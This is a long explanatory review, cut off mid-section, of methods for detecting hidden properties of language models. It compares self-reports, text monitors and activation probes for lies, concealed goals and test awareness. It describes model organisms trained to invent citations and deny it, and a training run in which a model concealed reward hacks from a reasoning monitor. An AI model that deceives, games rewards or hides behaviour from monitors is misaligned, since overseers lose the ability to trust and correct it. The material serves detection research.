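# Asking a Language Model Versus Probing Its Activations to Detect Hidden Properties

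## Background: hidden properties, answers and activations

A language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. A *hidden property* is something true of a model, or of its state during one reply, that cannot be determined from its ordinary visible output. For example, a reply can be fluent and confident even though the model contains the information that the reply is false. Researchers look for hidden properties mainly by asking the model about itself or by training a classifier, called a *probe*, on its activations, the numbers it computes while it reads and writes. Published scores alone rarely show which method works better, because one has often had more information, more labelled examples or a more favourable threshold than the other.

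Most of the research concerns four hidden properties. The first is whether the model believes what it has just said. Many of these studies count a statement as a lie if the model disbelieves it, whether or not it intends to mislead. The second is how likely the model's answer to a factual question is to be right, which the wording rarely conveys. The third is whether training has given the model a goal that it conceals. The fourth is whether the model has noticed that the conversation is a test, because if it has, its good behaviour may not carry over to ordinary use.

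These properties may not all leave a trace inside the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's choice to refuse a question or make up an answer from the correctness of the answer. The model's computation has to encode that choice because it produces it. Correctness depends on both the output and the world, so the model need not represent it at all. By the same reasoning, a concealed goal that steers replies must leave some trace, though a simple classifier might not be able to find it.

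### From tokens to activations

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, each vector has 4,096 entries. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the vector that came in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the vector after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

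h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ)),

where h′(ℓ) is the vector once attention has made its addition. This running sum is the *residual stream*, and the vectors a model computes at each layer and token are its *activations*. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

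A model's answer is therefore also computed from its activations, by applying weights trained to predict text to the last vector. A linear probe instead multiplies a vector from a chosen layer by weights that a researcher has fitted to labelled examples of the property. For Qwen3.5-397B, the probe has 4,096 weights and a constant. It can use information that never appears in the answer, but it needs the labelled examples first.

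### Two identical denials

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy of a model to invent academic citations when it answers questions about AI safety, and to deny this when asked. A second copy does not invent citations. When a user asks each copy whether it makes up citations, both answer "No", but only the first is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on real pairs of this kind. They used *model organisms*, which are models trained to have a known hidden property.

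A model's *self-report* is its answer to a direct question about the property. The printed answer doesn't reveal the property here, but the probabilities of the possible answers may. The model that invents citations may have come closer to printing "Yes" than a model without the habit. The *self-report logit* captures this by taking the log-probability of "Yes", the answer that confirms the habit, minus the log-probability of "No", whichever of the two the model prints.

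A language model acting as a *text monitor* can also look for the hidden property in the transcript. If the transcript contains only the question and the denial, the monitor receives the same input from both copies and cannot tell them apart. A *chain-of-thought monitor* can do better because it also reads the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained a citation-inventor and other organisms that discuss the hidden behaviour openly in their reasoning and then deny it in the reply. A monitor that reads such reasoning can easily detect the behaviour, as long as models keep writing it down.

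The two copies have different weights, so their activations differ even when their answers are the same. The activations would differ whether or not either copy was lying, so a detector could learn to tell the copies apart instead of detecting lies. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues showed this problem in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, using detectors trained on representations of the text itself. The detectors had learned to identify which model produced the text, so they caught 89% of deliberate underperformance when the test mixed several models but only 2% when the deceptive and honest examples came from the same model. A sound test of the model that invents citations therefore also needs honest denials from the same model, such as denials of goals it does not have.

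Self-report and text monitoring are easy to confuse because one model can do both. In self-report, the model answers in the first person about its own reply. A text monitor treats the conversation as a document about some AI, even if the monitor is the same model that wrote the reply. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, compared "Did you lie?" with a third-person question about the AI in the transcript, and the third-person version detected lies better across model sizes. The pronoun was not the only difference between the plain versions of the two prompts, because the self-report was a single letter while the monitor wrote a rationale before its score. Still, the result is relevant to *privileged access*, a model's access to facts about its own state that an outsider could not work out from the same text. A self-report that does no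 better than the same model's third-person reading is no evidence of privileged access.

### How a study establishes the truth

Every detector needs cases with known labels. An answer key can provide them for correctness. Lies and concealed goals are harder to label because the label depends on what the model believes, which nobody can look up. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence for a belief.

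The first is evidence in the context. If a tool reports that three tests failed and the model then tells its user that all of them passed, the transcript is enough to show that the model lied, assuming it took the context at face value. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that models always do. In a scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret agent with strong reasons to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well, but it also described the agent's posture and gaze, as a short story would. MASK's rules count the reply as dishonest, but it is unclear whether the model is better described as lying or as writing a character who lies, as a novelist does.

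A study can also ask the question neutrally, record the answer, and then ask again with some pressure to answer differently. A model that contradicts its neutral answer counts as lying. For one of their tests, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if the model had picked the same letter in all ten neutral attempts. The method assumes that the model's belief stays the same when the prompt changes. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a system prompt saying that it was Qwen, and found it very difficult to persuade the model otherwise. An instruction to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They concluded that the first prompt had probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere. Answers can also change for trivial reasons. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, review labels from this kind of questioning,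 about a quarter of the labels changed.

The remaining evidence comes from training. Researchers can rely on a model having learned well-known facts from its original training data, or they can instil a belief themselves, as with the citation-inventor. Both approaches assume that training produced a belief and not a habit of speech. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned to repeat the words by reflex. They surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that the organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For their own organisms, they looked for behaviour that depends on the belief without mentioning it. They trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or a man, and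 to deny knowing, then gave them tasks such as translating into French a text where the grammar forces a choice of gender. The organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on the trained belief in 78% of cases, and those built on the older Qwen 3.5 27B did so in 60%.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that verifying a model's beliefs to test lie detection is circular. Anyone who shows that a model believes the opposite of what it says has already detected a lie, so a test set with verified beliefs contains only lies that some method could catch, and it favours that method. Cooney and colleagues kept only transcripts whose written reasoning revealed the belief, which gave an advantage to the monitor that read the reasoning.

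Hollinsworth and colleagues divide falsehoods into two classes by where the evidence comes from. A falsehood is *contextual* when the evidence is in the context, so that anyone with the transcript could label it. It is *introspective* when labeling it requires knowledge of the particular model, such as its neutral answers or its training. (A true statement that the model believes is false also counts as a falsehood.) The citation-inventor's denial is introspective. The distinction affects what a comparison between a probe and a text monitor shows. On contextual falsehoods, the monitor has all the evidence it needs, so a probe that beats it makes better use of the same evidence. On introspective falsehoods, a monitor that can't see the model's reasoning lacks the evidence, so beating it proves little, and the model's self-report is a more informative comparison.

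### Scoring a detector

Imagine 100 lies and 900 honest replies, and a detector that gives each a suspicion score. Sorted from most to least suspicious, they fall into four bands:

| Band | Lies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20 | 0 |
| Next | 0 | 45 |
| Next | 80 | 0 |
| Lowest scores | 0 | 855 |

The usual summary of a detector's performance is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random lie scores above a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 100 lies and 900 honest replies form 90,000 pairs. The detector gets a pair wrong only when one of the 80 lower-scoring lies is paired with one of the 45 suspicious-looking honest replies, which happens in 80 × 45 = 3,600 pairs. Its AUROC is therefore 86,400 / 90,000 = 0.96, which looks excellent.

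Using the detector requires choosing a threshold, a score above which it flags a reply as a lie. Honest replies vastly outnumber lies in ordinary use, so the threshold has to be strict. A false-positive rate of 1% allows 9 false alarms among the 900 honest replies. The 20 highest-scoring replies in the table are lies and the next 45 are honest, so the detector catches 20 lies and reaches its limit of 9 false alarms before it gets to another lie. Its *recall* at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of lies it catches there, is 20%, even though its AUROC is 0.96.

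Plain accuracy would hide the fact that the detector misses most lies at the strict threshold. It classifies 911 of 1,000 replies correctly, while a detector that never raised an alarm would get 900. *Balanced accuracy*, the mean of the share of lies and the share of honest replies classified correctly, is (0.20 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.595. A looser threshold that flagged all 45 suspicious honest replies would catch every lie and raise balanced accuracy to 0.975, but its false-positive rate would be 5%.

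In practice, detectors with similar AUROCs can differ in how many bad cases they catch at a low false-positive rate. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which an AI agent secretly pursues a side task, the best probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.987, and the strongest text monitor without access to the reasoning reached 0.977. But with Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, one of their probes flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the bad steps than a monitor running on Kimi K3, at a 1% false-positive rate. For a weaker detector, the AUROC alone is enough to show the weakness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes, the best of which had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four benchmarks, so it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one about two times in three.

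It also matters which honest replies set the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, set theirs at a 1% false-positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, and reported that their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code had mistakenly computed the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies instead of from one score per reply. Correcting this lowered the recall in their replication from 96% to 73.2%. In their own tests on model organisms, a probe of the same design had a median AUROC of 0.75, meaning it scored lies above honest replies more often than not. But with a threshold carried over from ordinary chat, its median balanced accuracy was only 0.52, where chance is 0.50.

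Confidence needs a further measure because stated probabilities can be too high or too low even when they rank answers well. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states 90% confidence for 60 of them and gets 45 right (75%), a gap of 0.15. It states 60% confidence for the other 40 and gets 26 right (65%), a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

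A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help identify which answers to doubt. This model was right 71 times in all, so if it had stated 71% every time, its ECE would have been zero but its AUROC would have been 0.5. Conversely, halving every stated probability would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the calibration much worse.

### What a probe has to beat

A probe with a high AUROC may only have rediscovered something that was plain from the output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe adds. They first trained a combined classifier on everything available without activations: the prompt, the answer's text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Then they added the probe's score and recorded the change:

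gain = AUROC(output information + activations) − AUROC(output information).

Adding the probe gave a gain of about 0.004 on a task where models had to recall catalogue identifiers for computer-security weaknesses and attack techniques, and about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The probe on its own was stronger on the identifiers, even though it added less there. With one of the two models, the generated identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, so the activations could improve the prediction only slightly.

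Other studies of errors found similar results. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the confidence visible in a model's output removed 60.3% of the raw probe signal on average across 14 models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found that activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over the best baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the noise. For lies, the natural baseline is a text monitor, such as a model that reads the transcript. Apollo Research, where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did their work, reported that GPT-4o used this way performed comparably to their best probes, and that they had spent more effort refining the probes than the monitor.

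Choosing between asking and probing depends on whether computation or labelled data is scarcer. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, point out that asking needs no labelled examples but takes extra computation each time, whereas a probe can reuse activations the model has already computed but may need a lot of labelled data. In their tests on content moderation, factual errors and sentiment, asking the model with no training was a reasonable baseline, but probes could do substantially better with enough examples. Some of that advantage may come from the labelled examples rather than the activations. A fairer comparison would be between the probe and a classifier fitted to the model's answer scores on the same labelled data.

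## Asking the model: how an answer becomes a score and what it tracks

Researchers can ask a model a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you make up citations?", and simply read the reply. One reply is a single random draw, so a researcher who wants a finer score can ask many times and count the "Yes" replies. The self-report logit needs only one run:

self-report logit = log P("Yes") − log P("No").

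Suppose a model that invents citations would print "Yes" with probability 0.10, a copy without the habit would print it with probability 0.001, and each would otherwise print "No". With natural logarithms, the two compare as follows:

| | Invents citations | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely reply | No | No |
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Self-report logit | −2.20 | −6.91 |
| Chance of at least one "Yes" in ten draws | 65% | 1% |

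Someone who asks each model once will get two identical denials about 90% of the time. The logits still differ by 4.71, so the odds of an admission are 111 times higher for the model that invents citations.

Turning the logit into a verdict requires a threshold. A threshold of zero flags a model only if "Yes" is its more likely reply, so it would flag neither model here. A threshold of −4 would separate them, but the logits alone don't show that −4 is the right choice. To find it, a researcher needs answers from models known to have the habit and models known to lack it. So if a study compares printed answers with a probe whose threshold the researchers tuned on labelled examples, the probe has both a finer score and more information about where to set the threshold.

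Mathematically, the self-report logit is very similar to a linear probe. The raw score for each token is a weighted sum of the entries in the last vector, h. Rescaling the scores into probabilities shifts both logarithms by the same amount, which cancels in the subtraction. Leaving out some rescaling of h, this gives

self-report logit = (w_Yes − w_No) · h,

where w_Yes and w_No are the weights for the two tokens. A linear probe on the last layer has the same form and differs only in where its weights come from. But if an earlier layer contains evidence of the property and later layers remove it, a probe on the earlier layer can use that evidence and the logit can't.

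The formula works best when the reply has to begin with one of the two words. If a model is likely to begin with "I" or "As" instead, it puts little probability on either word, and the logit compares two unlikely replies. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the score depends on which reasoning it happened to generate, because once the reasoning ends in a decision to deny, the probability of "Yes" is close to zero whatever it was at the start. Averaging over several runs helps but takes more compute.

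Ratings can be scored in a similar way. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked models to rate their current state from 0 to 9. Instead of taking the printed digit, they averaged the ten digits, weighted by the probability of each:

rating = Σ d · P(d) / Σ P(d), with d running from 0 to 9.

If a model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, its rating is the probability-weighted average, 7.1. If the probabilities of 8 and 5 are swapped, the rating falls to 6.5, though 7 is still the most likely digit. Verbalized confidence, the probability a model states for its own answer, is also a number of this kind.

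An older method detects lies without asking the model whether it lied. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues followed a suspected lie with a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, most of them unrelated to it. They recorded how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" on each question, and trained a simple classifier on these scores using labelled lies and honest answers. The classifier doesn't need an admission, only a pattern of answers that differs after a lie. The method works without access to activations but needs labelled examples, as a probe does, so it is a fairer comparison for a probe than simply asking "Did you lie?"

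A model may also mention the property without being asked, in the reasoning it writes before a reply. Researchers can score this by searching for certain words or by having a text monitor read the reasoning. Because they don't ask about the property, no question can influence the result. But if the reasoning doesn't mention the property, the model may lack it or may just not have mentioned it.

### What a rating tracks

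A model's rating may depend on the state it is supposed to describe, on the conversation so far, or on the question itself. Martorell and Bianchi tried to separate these influences by comparing ratings with probe readings for the same states. They studied eight open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in 100 ten-turn conversations with each model. For each model, they trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They take no position on whether models experience any of these states.

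After each reply, they asked the model to rate each state, using separate copies of the conversation so that no later turn contained a question or a rating. They also read the probes before and after the question. The first reading averaged the probe's score over the reply the model had just written, to measure the state that the rating should ideally describe. The second came from the position just before the model printed its digit.

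The ratings were only weakly related to the earlier probe scores. Over the ten turns, the models' ratings of their wellbeing, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for the same states fell. Only impulsivity rose on both measures. Within single turns, ratings and probe scores were positively associated, with statistical significance, in 13 of the 32 combinations of model and state. In those 13, the probe scores explained on average only 2.0% of the variation in the ratings.

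When the probe was read after the question, the association was positive and significant in 19 of the 32 combinations, and in those the probe explained 13.6% of the variation. Both percentages leave out the combinations with no clear association, so they overstate how well ratings track the probe overall. The difference between them doesn't seem to come from reading a single position instead of a whole reply. When Martorell and Bianchi read the probe at the same position after the user's actual next message, with no rating question, the association was as weak as before.

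The question also changed what the probes measured, moving their scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the reading after an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them by the same amount, so the shift was not specific to questions about feelings. Both questions asked for a single digit, and some of the shift may come from preparing to print one. Little of the earlier state was left. Probe scores at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but only 0.12 when one of the replies answered a rating question.

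A poor match could also mean that the probes were bad. To check this, Martorell and Bianchi used *steering*, adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. They steered each model in both directions along each probe and had another model judge which of the two replies expressed more of the state. The judge picked the expected reply in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state. In a second check, they told the models to write in, for example, a happy or sad way, then removed the instruction before reading the probe. The probe scores differed in the expected direction in all 32 combinations, significantly so in 31. The probes therefore measure something about the mood a reply expresses, though perhaps not a state separate from the text.

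Steering also showed that ratings depend partly on the activations. With the conversation unchanged, moving the activations along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations. The average change was 0.9 to 2.1 points on the ten-point scale, depending on the state. In the two smallest Llama models, the researchers also steered along 20 random directions of the same size. Only four of the eight probe effects there were larger than all the random ones, so some of the change in ratings may come from disturbing the activations in any direction.

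The ratings were also not very specific to the state being rated. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the same state in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. The models' ratings of themselves also rose and fell with their ratings of the user, almost as much as with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person. A model that rated the general mood of the conversation would produce much the same pattern. Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings did not track the state before the question any better.

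In principle, a model could still use the activations from its earlier reply, because attention gives it access to them. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models did so. They used only one wording per state, didn't let the models reason before answering, and compressed all the models to save memory, so other set-ups might give better ratings.

These results matter more for some hidden properties than for others. Whether a model has noticed a test depends partly on its state at that moment, and a question about tests could easily change that state. A question doesn't alter the weights, so a goal that training has put there remains, though the question can affect whether the model reports it.

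Self-reports can also disagree with behaviour. Martorell and Bianchi cite *The Personality Illusion*, in which Han, Kocielnik and colleagues compared the personality traits that models reported in questionnaires with their behaviour in tasks. The reported traits didn't reliably predict the behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its questionnaire answers as intended, but had little or no consistent effect on what it did. So a self-rating that changes as intended after an intervention may still predict the model's behaviour poorly.

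### Whether models have privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether models have privileged access to their own states, and part of the disagreement is about what would count as evidence.

One test of introspection is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) fine-tuned one model to answer questions about how it would respond to a given prompt, and trained a second model on the same information about the first one's behaviour. The first model's predictions were more accurate, so it seems to have used something other than that information. It may have worked out what it would say and then described the result, which would give it a real advantage over an outsider without requiring it to inspect its own state.

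*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett et al., 2025) tested whether models know the preferences they were trained to have. Models were fine-tuned to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each option's features, then asked how much each feature mattered. They reported the weights fairly accurately. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge or from the question. They may have recalled facts about themselves learned during training, without observing the decision as it happened. A stored fact about a concealed goal would be just as useful to someone looking for that goal.

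The most disputed evidence comes from *concept injection*. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) found a vector that represents a known concept, such as bread, and added it to the model's activations. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The comparison runs used the same text with no injection, so a model that answered correctly more often than chance must have been affected by the injection.

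Lindsey found that models could sometimes notice when a concept had been injected into their activations and name it. Some could also distinguish their own replies from words that researchers had substituted, by recalling what they had intended to say. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best, but Lindsey called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

A model may answer correctly in these tests without detecting the injection. Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread, so naming the concept is weak evidence of detection. A "Yes" can also mislead. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025), which repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, points out that an injection may make a model more inclined to say "Yes" to any question. The model would then appear to detect injections without responding to anything specific about them.

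The self-report logit makes it possible to check for this. *Introspection or entropy* describes a test that measures the model's lean towards "Yes" with and without the injection:

shift(q) = logit with injection − logit without injection, for question q.

The researcher calculates the shift for a question about injected thoughts and for a factual question whose correct answer is "No". If the shifts are equally large, the injection has only made the model more likely to say "Yes" in general. If the first shift is larger, that general tendency can't explain all of it. The same check would help with any yes-or-no self-report, since a model with a hidden goal may also differ from its control copy in how readily it says "Yes".

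*Latent Introspection* (2026) used control questions of this kind on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and found smaller shifts on them than on the question about injections. The researchers injected the concept earlier in the conversation and asked about it afterwards, which separated the injection from the answer. The model's answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, a little over half of the 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts.

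The model usually denied the injection in its printed answers, but the researchers found signs of detection in its intermediate layers. They used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's own final word-scoring step to those layers. A more informative prompt raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, so a bare question alone would have suggested that the model couldn't detect injections at all. A probe and a self-report can therefore disagree because of the prompt, even when the model has the relevant information.

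Other attempts to repeat Lindsey's result have been less successful. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a search over many injection strengths, then over combinations of layer and strength, that found no case meeting Lindsey's strict criteria. In other experiments, large open models detected that something was wrong but could not name the concept involved. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

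### Two tests of what the models know

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the positive results. It argues that introspection in a strong sense has two requirements. The model must have privileged access, meaning that the answer can't be available from the input alone. It must also represent something *about* its own states, which the paper calls second-order computation. It isn't enough for an answer to depend on the model's activations, because every answer does, including whether a film review is positive, and nobody thinks classifying a review requires introspection.

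In some experiments, a model learns to predict labels that researchers have derived from its own activations. Ji-An Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran models on short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They trained a probe to tell the ethical and unethical descriptions apart, then divided the descriptions into two groups by probe score. Next they put some descriptions and their groups into a fresh prompt and asked the model to assign new descriptions to the groups. The models did well, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models could monitor their activations.

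However, the groups also corresponded closely to whether the action was wrong, which a model can judge from the description. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on randomly shuffled ethical labels. This probe still defined a direction in the model's activations, and a model that could read its own activations freely could in principle have learned it. But accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group.

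Ji-An Li and colleagues had also created labels from the activations rather than from ethical judgments, by splitting the descriptions into groups along the directions in which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these labels using only the vectors that the tokens have before the first layer, averaged over each description. With as many labelled examples as the model had in its prompt, the classifier matched or beat the model, so predicting the labels this well didn't require any later activations.

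Experiments by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicting beliefs have a similar problem. A prompt might tell a model that Rome is the capital of France, and the model then had to predict how strongly its activations favoured its original belief or the new claim. Across two models and two versions of the task, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only a pair of names from the prompt, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48% to 57% of the time. This shows that the names alone help predict the answer, but not that classifiers are better learners, because they could learn from up to 450 examples while the models had 30.

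These experiments cannot show whether the models got their answers from the text. The shuffled labels are a demanding test, because a model might have access to beliefs or goals that affect its replies and still be unable to learn an arbitrary direction from a few examples. But anyone who claims that a self-report is privileged should train a classifier on the input alone and check that the self-report does better.

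Concept injection passes that test by design, since it leaves the text unchanged. Singh and colleagues instead questioned whether the models detected injections specifically. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a model that detected only the unusual state would have given the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, "gaslight", in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody tampers with its activations. Four open models often classified these cases as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two.

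This is consistent with a detector that responds to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues describe a simple rule that would do the same: print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably, and the report would depend on the model's internal state, but the model would have no understanding of what the report was about. They couldn't run their test on the Claude model that Lindsey used because only Anthropic has access to it. Claude might do better, but this test hasn't yet provided evidence of that.

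For detecting hidden properties, the second requirement matters less than the first. An investigator who wants to know whether a model invents citations needs the model's answer to depend on that habit, but doesn't need the model to represent its own representations. A general alarm would still make a bad detector, because it would go off for unusual prompts as well as for lies or hidden goals. A threshold strict enough to avoid these false positives might miss most real cases.

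In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller repeated the existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. He also looked at how accurate answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states. This habit could hide an ability as well as distort the measurement, because a model might deny an injection that affected it. Shiller describes the overall results as "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection. He thinks the best candidates for introspection are models that outsiders can't examine directly, and that researchers with special access now have to show that those models are different.

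The case for privileged access is therefore strongest where researchers have trained a model on the relevant behaviour or on reporting it. Binder and colleagues and Plunkett and colleagues both found accurate reports that the question alone couldn't explain. The critics have a stronger case against the claim that models can generally observe their own internal processes, especially for open models without such training. Neither position settles whether a model will admit a goal it was trained to conceal, because a model can have access to a fact and still deny it.

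### When training changes the reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning avoids the problem that a question can change the answer. But training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning without improving its behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case of this at Google, in which a training penalty for *reward hacks* was mistakenly also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to get a high score in training without doing the task as intended.

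Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and did not contribute to any released model. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features typical of reward hacks became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who counted only the words would have concluded that the model was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

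A monitor that relies on the model mentioning its hacks could catch at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end, even if it recognised every mention. Its false-positive rate might not change, so a check on honest solutions might not show that the monitor had become worse.

The model might have stopped mentioning hacks for some other reason, such as learning to write shorter reasoning. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the penalty. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause, although the comparison involves only two runs. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

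Models may also be able to leave things out of their reasoning without a penalty of this kind. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) cites results from CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than every model current in October 2026, and Gemini models in general scored higher than OpenAI's. Nobody knew this about Gemini 3.1 Pro when Google released it, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A high score doesn't show that a model controls its reasoning to hide anything, but it does make the absence of a confession there weaker evidence that the model had nothing to confess.

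## Probing activations: how a probe is trained and what its score tracks

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to train a deception probe, using a method from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They take about 200 simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and insert each one as the model's reply in two transcripts, so the reply has the same words in both. In one transcript they instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a deceptive one. Then they run Google's Gemma 2 9B on the transcripts and save its layer 20 activations for every token of the reply.

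The researchers drop the last five tokens because by the end of the sentence the activations may reveal whether the statement is true, and the probe could learn to detect that instead. For example, a statement that begins "The blue whale is the" could still end with "largest" or "smallest". They average the remaining vectors to get one per transcript and put all the entries on a common scale. They label each transcript by whether the model was told to be honest or to deceive. The probe therefore learns how an instruction to deceive affects the activations, which may differ from how they change when a model deceives without one.

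The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which turns a vector h into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for deceptive examples and low for honest ones. It does this by minimising the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), plus a penalty on large weights. A simpler method sets w without optimisation, as the mean vector of the deceptive examples minus the mean vector of the honest ones.

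The two methods can give different probes. Suppose each vector has only two entries, x and y, and the researcher has two honest replies and two lies:

| Reply | (x, y) | Score from class means: 2x | Score from logistic regression: x − y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Honest B | (2, 3) | 4 | −1 |
| Lie C | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Lie D | (4, 3) | 8 | 1 |

The honest replies average (1, 2) and the lies average (3, 2), so the difference is (2, 0) and the score is 2x. This probe gives B and C the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Logistic regression with a light penalty gives weights close to w = (1, −1) and b = 0. Subtracting y cancels the variation in x that is unrelated to lying. With these weights, the honest replies get p = 0.27 and the lies get p = 0.73. Doubling the weights would change these to 0.12 and 0.88. Larger weights would always fit these four replies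 better, so training needs the penalty to limit them.

Half of the training examples were lies, so a p of 0.73 doesn't mean that a reply in ordinary use has a 73% chance of being a lie. To set a threshold, the researcher can run the probe on ordinary text and find the score that only 1% of replies exceed. If that score is 0.8, the probe flags C and D but not a new reply at (3, 2.5), whose score is 0.5, even though its p is 0.62. Natarajan and colleagues make a related correction when they compare different probes' scores, by subtracting each probe's median score on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and replies.

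The researcher also has to choose a layer. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained deception probes at every layer of six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was near chance in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through and then declined slightly. Natarajan and colleagues found little difference among layers 20, 25 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Those layers are all in the middle or later part of the model, so the two results are compatible.

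### Reading many tokens and layers

A 100-token reply has 100 vectors at each layer, but a basic probe takes only one as input. Last-token pooling keeps only the final vector, which can contain information from all the earlier tokens through attention. Mean pooling averages over the tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by scoring each token and then averaging the scores. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the vectors first, and the token scores also show where in the reply the score is high.

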